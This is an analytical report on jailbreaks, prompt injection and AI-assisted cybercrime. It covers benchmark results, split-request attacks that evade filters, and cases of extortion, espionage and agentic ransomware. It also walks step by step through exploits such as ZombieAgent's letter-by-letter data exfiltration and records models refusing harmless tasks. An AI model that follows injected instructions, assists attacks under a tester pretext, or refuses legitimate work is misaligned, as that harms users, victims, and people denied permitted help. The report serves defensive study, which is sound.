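Experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggest why wording matters so much. According to Willison (2026), the researchers took a request that a model should refuse and added an invented rule allowing it, written in the style of the model's own private reasoning. Models such as gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could treat the added text as their own reasoning and comply.

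Rewording that kept the meaning cut average attack success from 61% to 10%. A human reader would hardly notice the difference. The models seem to have identified the source of a text largely by its style, even though markers in the input showed where the text came from. The researchers call this role confusion.

The example is a jailbreak, but the same confusion could lead a model to mistake an email for an instruction from the user. It also makes test results less reliable. If rewording alone can cut attack success sixfold, a developer who trains a model to resist one style of attack may see a large improvement on a fixed test while another style still works. The researchers expect developers to keep countering attacks one at a time until models can really tell who is speaking.

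### One attempt or two hundred

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) addressed the same weakness in testing, and its attacks broke all twelve published defences they targeted. A defence has to be in place before the attack arrives, so a fair test lets the attacker study the defence and revise the attack after seeing each result.

Anthropic cites that paper in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026. Anthropic ran its own adaptive test with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. VentureBeat noted that the results varied widely with the agent's task. These are the figures with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

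| Setting | Extra safeguards | After 1 attempt | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | off | 0% | 0% |
| Writing code | on | 0% | 0% |
| Operating a screen | off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a screen | on | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Part of that contrast may come from the attacker rather than the setting. An earlier version of Shade no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the screen test with extended thinking, so Gray Swan built a stronger one. On the same type of task with extended thinking off, the old version succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 0.29% of single attempts and the new one in 20.0%. A stronger attacker might also succeed in the coding test, where the success rate is still zero.

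The figures for 200 attempts count an attacker's goal as reached if at least one attempt succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of this after *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With *p* = 0.178, that is about 98% after twenty attempts (1 − 0.822²⁰) and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, which independent attempts would reach after about eight. With the safeguards on, the formula gives 87% after twenty attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was only 57.1%, which independent attempts would again reach after about eight.

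The outcomes of the attempts were therefore strongly correlated, probably because some goals were much harder to achieve than others. All the success rates for the screen test after 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 goals. If so, attacks on the unprotected model achieved 11 goals and failed on three. If every attempt at one of those 11 goals had a 22.7% chance of success and attempts at the other three had none, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 17.8%, which matches the measured rate. The share of goals achieved would reach 78% after 20 attempts, and the remaining 180 attempts would add almost nothing.

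An attacker who wants one of the three resistant actions could fail on every attempt, while one who would accept any of the others needs only a few tries. The safeguards seem to have reduced the number of goals lost from 11 to 8, though a difference that small could be partly luck. An adaptive attacker also learns from earlier attempts, so it should succeed more often than the formula predicts. It succeeded less often, which suggests that differences between goals outweighed any such learning.

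The same pattern develops gradually in an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The first prediction is fairly close but the second is much too high, so a published one-attempt rate is a poor basis for estimating how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

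Anthropic thinks real attacks would succeed less often than those in its screen test, because the test attacker had been optimised against Claude, the agent could always find the injected text, and the scenarios were simpler than real work. These points are fair, but they apply less to an attacker who can easily practise on his own account.

### Refusals and split requests

Tests of misuse give equally uneven results. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 hacking tasks, five times each. The targets were government, health care, power and transport websites, which the researchers think no agent should help attack. To make the tasks realistic without harming anyone, they passed real websites through their own software, which added pages containing known flaws.

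Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of these tasks, and three of those six never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62% and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%. Most of the models were also good at finding the flaws, which refusal rates don't measure. The requests described an authorised security test with a defined scope, and the models often gave that as their reason for complying. Whether such a request counts as a jailbreak depends on who sends it, because an honest tester would write much the same thing.

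The models also refused the wrong tasks. When Jones and colleagues put crude practice pages behind real-looking web addresses, three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of these harmless tasks. Neither Claude model had refused in the realistic test. The wording of the request and the web address seem to have influenced the models more than the page's content. When the address suggested a test machine, every model mistook a real site for a development server at least 85% of the time. A model examined the target and then refused because of what it found in only 18 of the 800 realistic runs.

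A user can also hide a harmful purpose by spreading it over several requests. Brown and colleagues tested this with an attacker who has two models, a weak one without safeguards and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model lacks the knowledge to answer a harmful question itself, so it breaks the question into harmless-looking ones. The strong model answers these because none of them reveals the purpose, and the weak model combines the answers.

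Brown and colleagues selected 50 multiple-choice biology questions from 4,800 candidates. They chose questions that weak models mostly got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that several strong, more willing models answered the same way. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised that to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%.

The 49-point rise overstates what the attacker gained because refusals count as wrong answers, while guessing alone would get some multiple-choice questions right. Brown and colleagues therefore use the score the weak model gets on its own as the baseline. That score was close to random guessing, so the uplift was still large. But the answer key is based on agreement between models rather than on experiments, and choosing the right option on a test is much easier than making anything.

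Splitting a question into parts helped most against the models with the strictest refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and ordinary jailbreaks worked better on it than splitting did. Splitting makes the results worse on questions that a model is willing to answer, because the weak model loses some accuracy when it divides the question and reassembles the answers.

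### The newest models

Injection success rates have fallen quickly in 2026, at least on the benchmarks that developers report. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models have scored better still on Gray Swan's tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on one of them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so the 2.0% and 8.5% rates can't be used to rank the models.

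Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if attacks truly succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in twenty. The result also depends on how hard the attackers tried, as the screen test of Opus 4.6 showed.

OpenAI's internal tests of Astra found lower attack success rates than Gray Swan's tests did. In OpenAI's tests, single indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time, compared with 3.77% for the previous model. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in these tests, so Gray Swan's attacks are better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. Even Gray Swan's attacks are not wholly independent of the developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analysed a large public injection competition, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

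In another OpenAI test, the agent could find a message board while doing a browsing task. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra looked at the board and sometimes engaged with it, but never followed the instructions.

Newer models do not always resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance while preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller version, and changed what the models refuse in high-risk areas to compensate, according to documentation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Comparisons between generations can also exaggerate improvement. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to score badly. To check that Astra could resist more than the attacks used in its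 training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

Models can be more vulnerable to both attacks when they operate a screen. Opus 4.6 had its worst injection results in this setting, and Anthropic found that it and Opus 4.5 were also more susceptible to misuse there. In some tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons and other serious crimes. Their training to refuse such requests in conversation carried over only partly to clicking and typing.

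### What jailbreak defences cost

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests that look harmful, and its main drawback is that the model also refuses some people who mean no harm. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Safety instructions can help without retraining. Anthropic found that including them in the system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests in its own chat product, though developers who use the model without that prompt don't get the benefit.

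Filters can catch what the model itself lets through. Anthropic set them very cautiously for Claude Fable 5, the public version of its strongest hacking model at the time. Mowshowitz estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that they fired on about 5% of ordinary queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model. Mowshowitz thought the false alarms were worth accepting, since the realistic alternative was having only the weaker model.

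Better filters can block fewer harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, with a larger drop for security than for biology. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Security and biology professionals can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser filters. The decision to allow a request then depends partly on who sends it, and not only on its text, which an attacker can disguise. Honest users who can't or won't prove who they are still face the stricter filters.

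Split requests are hard for any filter that looks at one message at a time. Brown and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rated a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. An off-the-shelf filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

Monitoring users works better than monitoring individual messages. Brown and colleagues kept a list of each user's most suspicious requests and had a larger model judge them together, which raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86. The provider can then ban the user's account. An attacker can respond by opening several accounts or by burying harmful requests among harmless ones. The second tactic still caused many more false alarms. User-level monitoring also requires the provider to keep people's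 conversations. Users of Fable 5, for example, had to accept 30 days of data retention.

Bans are difficult mainly because attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of malicious users while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent people for every attacker it caught. A provider can have staff review those accounts, but it can't simply close them all. None of these measures stops someone who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware.

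### What injection defences cost

An attacker who uses prompt injection needs no account with the provider, so there may be nobody to ban, but training and filters still help. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.6, with up to ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 2.83% of scenarios without extra safeguards, 0.26% with the older safeguards and 0.77% with the newer ones. The last two figures correspond to one scenario and three, so the newer safeguards may be no worse than the older ones. They also produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real use, which makes them a good choice for anyone who wants the agent to finish its work.

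Narrow permissions, such as Atlas's logged-out mode, limit the damage but rule out some useful tasks, and they work only against the harms they cover. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw with limits on network traffic and file access. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 45.8% of cases in NemoClaw and 40.0% in ordinary OpenClaw. The difference may be due to chance, but the limits didn't help much. In some cases the attacker was trying to get false details into an email the agent was drafting, which a limit on network traffic doesn't prevent.

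Confirmations let the user catch an action that the agent shouldn't take. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, for instance before making a purchase. In simulated workplaces, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate started lower and fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and Astra's rate of data leaks hardly changed. These tests were difficult because of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so they are only indirect evidence about injection.

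This policy is also just text in the model's input, so an injection that takes control of the model might lead it to act without asking the user. A payment system that requires the user's approval for every payment, whatever the model does, avoids that problem. But each extra approval takes time, and someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may not look closely at the next one.

In designs such as CaMeL, ordinary software, not the model, decides whether an action is allowed. CaMeL sets the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the software then checks every step against the permissions that the request justifies. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes, uses information-flow control, an older idea from computer security. The software labels data by source and stops data labelled untrusted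 from influencing sensitive actions. The protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording his message 200 times.

These designs make agents less flexible. No software can plan a request like "do what my landlord's email asks" before the agent reads the email, so the system has to refuse, ask the user about each step, or let the email shape the plan and lose some of the protection. The designs limit routine jobs with known steps, such as paying the same bill every month, much less. Even for those jobs, they control where information goes but can't establish whether it is true. If the user wants figures from a web page in a report, the designs allow the agent to copy a false figure from that page.

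## Reports of criminals and spies using AI assistants

Attack tests measure how often an attack works in a laboratory, but not how often anyone tries it on a real victim. Evidence of misuse outside the laboratory comes mainly from two sources. AI developers and security companies have described break-ins in which a model did most of the work, while academics who read criminals' forums have found people using AI mainly for spam, romance scams and ordinary programming. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be right because they cover different criminals. Neither source can show how much harm AI added.

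### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, health care providers and emergency services.

The extortionist already knew how to break into networks, and gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, tools and rules for choosing targets. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks and disguised malware to get it past antivirus software. It also read the victims' stolen financial records to work out what each could pay, then wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid, so the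 only known harm is the theft of data, including patient records and bank details.

The same file contained a cover story that the user was an authorised security tester. This counts as a jailbreak, but it took no technical skill. Jones and colleagues tested this pretext on realistic websites, and it worked on most models.

AI also helped a much less skilled criminal that summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that someone with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware that a model had written.

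Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies by a group the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but did not estimate the damage.

The group was skilled and well funded, and had built its own software to run many copies of Claude alongside standard hacking tools. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own, much like the split requests that Brown and colleagues tested. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator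 spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure doesn't measure uplift, since an ordinary password cracker also does nearly all of the work once somebody starts it. A state-backed group could presumably have done a lot without Claude. The operators also had to check Claude's output, which included made-up passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries.

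### Six hundred firewalls

In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a much less capable attacker, a Russian-speaking person or small group with low to medium technical skill that was apparently after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this attacker got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic in and out of a network) in over 55 countries.

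The firewalls' owners had left the control pages open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second login step, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. AI-written scripts sorted the settings and passwords stolen from each device. In several organisations, the attacker then copied the complete database of login credentials and tried to reach the backups, which is often a step towards ransomware. AWS doesn't report any ransom or financial loss. There were fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several of the firewalls.

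AI helped much less against harder targets. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against patched systems and closed ports. The models wrote technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't fix them when they failed and usually moved on to somebody with weaker defences. Unskilled attackers have always worked this way using other people's tools, but this one could have tools made to order. Guessing common passwords is an old technique with plenty of existing software, so an attacker like this could probably have got into many of the same firewalls without AI. The models may have helped more afterwards, by sorting hundreds of stolen configurations and planning attacks on networks the attacker didn't understand.

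AWS doesn't mention a jailbreak. The attacker used at least two commercial models, and once asked one of them for a plan to get further into a victim's network, giving it the network's full layout and working passwords. It isn't clear how the attacker worded this request or whether any model refused anything. A plain request would have been enough for much of the other work, because network administrators also need scripts that read firewall settings.

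Amazon could reconstruct all this because the attacker left attack plans, victims' details and source code on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker might have left almost no evidence.

### Ransomware that lost its key

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) explains that the agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then attacked a separate database server. It ran more than 600 pieces of code. After one login failed, it found the cause and sent a working correction in 31 seconds. The code was full of comments explaining each choice, which models routinely write but people rarely include in throwaway commands.

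This is good evidence that a model was writing the code, but the attack may still have needed a skilled person. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), Clark said that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it hadn't found on the victim's systems, so somebody had probably stolen it earlier. Clark's conclusion that the skill needed for ransomware has dropped to the cost of running an agent is too strong, because at least in this case the attacker also needed that password.

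The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so Clark thinks the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that programmers' manuals use as an example. The address is a real account and may belong to the attacker, but the model may have copied it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

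Sysdig knew of only one victim when it published the case, and it didn't name the victim or estimate the loss. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the attackers needed a jailbreak, because Sysdig hasn't identified the model they used. CyberScoop reports evidence that they used several models, but it names only the companies whose access keys the agent was looking for. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would also fit the evidence.

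Clark also reports that the agent acted on ordinary text planted on a machine it was attacking, so attackers' agents may be vulnerable to prompt injection too.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes very different groups using agents in similar ways. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products couldn't detect it. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose collective of data thieves, used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

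A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from one platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up a movement's supporters by name. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat. That may be right, but the activist had also built a custom scanning tool and exploited a previously undocumented website flaw. Claude helped with the exploit, and it is hard to say how much it contributed to the rest without knowing what the activist could do beforehand.

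The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model and charge the use to a customer's account. Stolen keys make attackers harder to ban because their requests are mixed in with an honest customer's. One Russian-speaking criminal got such keys by prompt injection. He planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system that made it reveal its keys, then used the keys to run other agents in further attacks. He tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days.

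Anthropic also says that how much harm an attack does is separate from how autonomously the AI acts, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. All the malicious hacking it found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, rather than its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards.

AI can also produce a lot of propaganda without necessarily doing much harm. A French advertising firm used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few people seem to have read most of them. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached a real audience because it already had a radio station. Its operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.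 The refusal seems to have prevented the most serious harm, but the broadcasts continued.

### What criminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums, dated from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. The forum users discussed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models of those years.

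Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI on the forums but little success with it. Beginners had little use for AI-written attack code because the forums were already full of ready-made scripts. People who could program used chatbots to fix errors and save time, much as programmers elsewhere did. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. Some sellers offered "dark AI" with the safeguards supposedly removed, but the apparent makers of one well-known product admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that a common ChatGPT jailbreak would work as well or better.

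Jailbreaks became harder to use. From late 2024, forum users complained that methods were difficult to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Jailbreaks for open-weight models lasted longer, because a downloaded model doesn't change, but those models were slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hold back ordinary criminals, even though people can get around them. This is some of the best real-world evidence that safeguards matter. But the criminals' most common programming tasks didn't require a jailbreak, because they were so ordinary that no model would have refused them.

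AI had been adopted most in businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Even these took a lot of manual work, often for a few hundred dollars a week. Some romance scammers complained that their victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. Hughes and colleagues are more worried about harassment, where people were selling fake nude images for a dollar each.

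They later extended the study to 10 July 2026 by closely reading another 575 discussions. From January, forum users had taken up Claude for programming in large numbers, just as legitimate companies had. They still used it mostly for general software, and beginners complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of it. The extended study period overlaps with the Amazon case and the ransomware attack, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference between the forums and the threat reports. However, the period ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

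A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), followed fraud from preparation to money laundering. It analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments on Dread, a large dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. People talked about AI in the communities for learning skills and methods, but hardly at all in those for carrying out fraud and laundering the proceeds. Criminals may not be using AI in those later stages yet, or they may say less once they are committing the crime. The board about attacking banks also had only 1,476 posts, compared with 31,133 on the main fraud board.

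Forum studies miss private groups and people who keep a good method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming hacking, somebody would be selling tools or guides for it, as happened with earlier techniques. That argument was strong when attackers had to buy tools from each other, but it is weaker for agents because someone who can subscribe to Claude Code has less need of a criminal supplier. Forum users who asked for certain AI bots were told to use the legitimate companies' products.

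Police figures come closer to measuring losses. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. That is about $40,000 per complaint, and roughly 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The FBI total also includes the full loss from scams that would have worked without AI, and it doesn't show how many scams involved a jailbreak.

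### Who gets caught

A developer can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledged this in its espionage report, but said the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models too. That is plausible, though Anthropic gave no evidence from those models.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical misuse, so averaging them would make misuse look worse than it usually is. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have a reason to present a small experiment as a major trend, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe. AI developers have more mixed motives, because a report of misuse is embarrassing but also advertises how capable their model is and how closely they watch for abuse.

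Counting all the accounts a developer bans avoids some of this selection. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Still, the count includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. One person can hold several accounts, and a rise in bans might mean only that detection has improved.

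Attackers who make few requests, reveal little about their purpose or run an open-weight model on their own hardware are much less likely to appear in these reports. Investigators who find a break-in may not be able to tell that AI was involved. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents did work that would normally take people around two weeks. The attacker told investigators during negotiations that the attack had used leading AI models. People demanding a ransom have a reason to seem formidable, so their claims are weak evidence on their own.

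The known cases therefore probably undercount misuse, but they can also make AI's contribution to each attack look larger than it was, because none of them has a control group. If, for example, the firewall attacker could have reached 400 of the 600 devices with existing tools, AI would account for the other 200, but nobody knows the real figure. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams and more abusive internet addresses after ChatGPT came out, though many other things changed over that period.

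Developers' reports would be more useful if they included what attackers did after losing their accounts. If an attacker carried on at the same pace with an open-weight model, the closed model had added little, and so had any jailbreak. If the break-ins stopped or became clumsier, the closed model had probably added more. Developers can't see this on their own, but the victims and the police sometimes can.

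## Injected instructions in products people use

Researchers often disclose prompt injection flaws in real products, and the web contains text aimed at AI agents, but confirmed victims are much harder to find. Journalists tend to describe a demonstration, a suspicious web page and a theft in much the same tone, even though criminals may never have used the demonstrated flaw and the page may never have fooled an agent.

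### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Users can link ChatGPT to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and other services through what OpenAI calls connectors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, and two colleagues showed that a single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a linked Gmail inbox. Hidden instructions in the email made the agent add the data to the end of a web address the attacker owned and open it, so the data appeared in the attacker's server records. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it found them.

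Babo then found a way around that rule, which he describes in Radware's *ZombieAgent*. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions and a set of ready-made web addresses, each standing for one letter or digit.
2. Some time later, the user asks ChatGPT to do something with her mail. It reads the inbox, including the attacker's email.
3. The model follows the hidden instructions, finds some private information and opens the addresses in the order that spells it out.
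4. The attacker reads the information from his server records, one character at a time.

ChatGPT never changed an address, so it never broke OpenAI's rule. The requests went out from OpenAI's servers, where neither the user's computer nor her employer's network could detect them. The method was slow, at about one request per character, so it suited a password or a customer's name better than a whole mailbox.

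Babo also made the attack last by using a file that, when the user shared it with ChatGPT, could add the attacker's instructions to ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then leaked data whenever the user wrote to it. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking the memory in any conversation that used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read the memory first and use the connector afterwards. In another version, ChatGPT leaked the email addresses it found in the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same hostile message to each one. Babo also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, which hurts the user without any data leaving her account.

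Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

Radware describes only demonstrations. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), adds that data thefts "had already occurred", but nothing in Radware's account supports this. Victim counts based on that database may therefore be too high.

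A similar trick worked on Claude in July 2026. Claude could open only addresses that came from the user, a web search or a page it had already read. Ayush Paul built a website whose links let Claude spell out information by moving from page to page, and used it to obtain a user's name, home city and employer, as Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* (2026). Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, stopped Claude from following links in pages it fetches.

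Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, needed one click. According to Fox News, the security company Varonis found that a link to Copilot could contain a question, which Copilot answered as soon as the page loaded. Copilot checked a first request more strictly than a repeated one, so the attacker used hidden text to request everything twice. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, and the exchange could continue for a while after the user closed the tab. The attacker could access past conversations and some personal data in the user's Microsoft account. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, and Fox News reports no evidence that anyone had used it in real attacks before then. The flaw did not affect the business version of Copilot.

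Reprompt placed the attacker's text where the user's own request normally goes. Because the text appears to come from the user, developers would gain little protection against this attack by training a model to trust its user more than it trusts strangers.

In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker take another user's data. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a workspace that can't communicate directly with other users' containers. But all the containers fetched software from the same internal service, and any of them could leave notes there that the others could read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains how an attacker could exploit this. The victim first had to receive a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker that directed ChatGPT to the notes. ChatGPT then answered her question normally while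 collecting instructions from the service and leaving her data there. In the demonstration, the data came from her Gmail account. OpenAI has closed this route.

| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Data within reach | Known real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZombieAgent | ask ChatGPT for help with her mail | linked mail, files and code, past chats, stored memories | none; demonstrations only |
| Reprompt | click a link | past chats and some account data | no evidence |
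| Cross-account flaw | use a prompt or shared chat from the attacker | the conversation and any linked apps | none reported |

A lack of evidence that attackers exploited a flaw is weak reassurance unless someone looked for it. Microsoft's statement about Reprompt covers the fix and further safeguards but doesn't mention a search for victims.

These three are a small sample. Most of the 45 entries in Willison's list are researchers' disclosures, and in August 2025 Johann Rehberger alone published a report a day. In January 2026 a hostile email caused Superhuman's mail assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them medical or legal, to an outsider's online form. In July Håkon Måløy demonstrated a Word document whose hidden instructions copy themselves into any document that Microsoft's Copilot writes from it. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix but still had none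 that covered the whole class of attack.

Counting injection flaws is also getting harder, because some newer attacks only partly fit the definition. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks each action instead of asking the user. In July 2026 an outside company hired by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. By late August Rehberger had an attack that he says works 80% of the time, according to *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* (Willison, 2026). It gets Claude to unpack a downloaded archive and run innocent-looking code, which loads a malicious file from the archive. A reader objected that Claude never follows a hostile instruction in this attack, and Willison agreed that it isn't classic prompt injection. The attacker's code still runs on the user's computer, so the number of injection flaws could fall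 without users being any safer.

### Hostile text on the open web

In April 2026, two groups searched for injections that other people had planted. One of them, the security company Forcepoint, searched live websites for stock phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* examines ten of the injections found.

Two of the injections were attempts to get money. One gave full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed agents to a donation page. A third contained a command to delete files, possibly backups. A fourth was a request for a secret API key, but it also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking puzzles, so it may well have been part of a game. Another directed agents to an administration page.

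The rest look mostly like pranks or advertising. Two were meant to stop a model from answering questions about the page. One of these said that the copyright owner forbade it and suggested a poem about corn instead, and the other was labeled "AI funnies". Another page steered users to its own website. A fourth was written to make a model credit the page's author, mention his consulting work and use the word "cows" often. The last was hidden in a part of the page meant for screen readers, and Sewani thinks it may have been a test to see which agents are vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls several of the ten "fairly innocuous".

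Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he doesn't name a victim or an agent that followed any of these instructions. He also takes the exact sum and detailed steps in the PayPal text as signs of a serious attack, which they could be, but a joke might include them too. A user could lose the $5,000 only if their agent had saved payment details and permission to pay without asking.

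Google's researchers searched far more of the web using Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month, mostly from the English-speaking web. They looked for known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify each match by purpose, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

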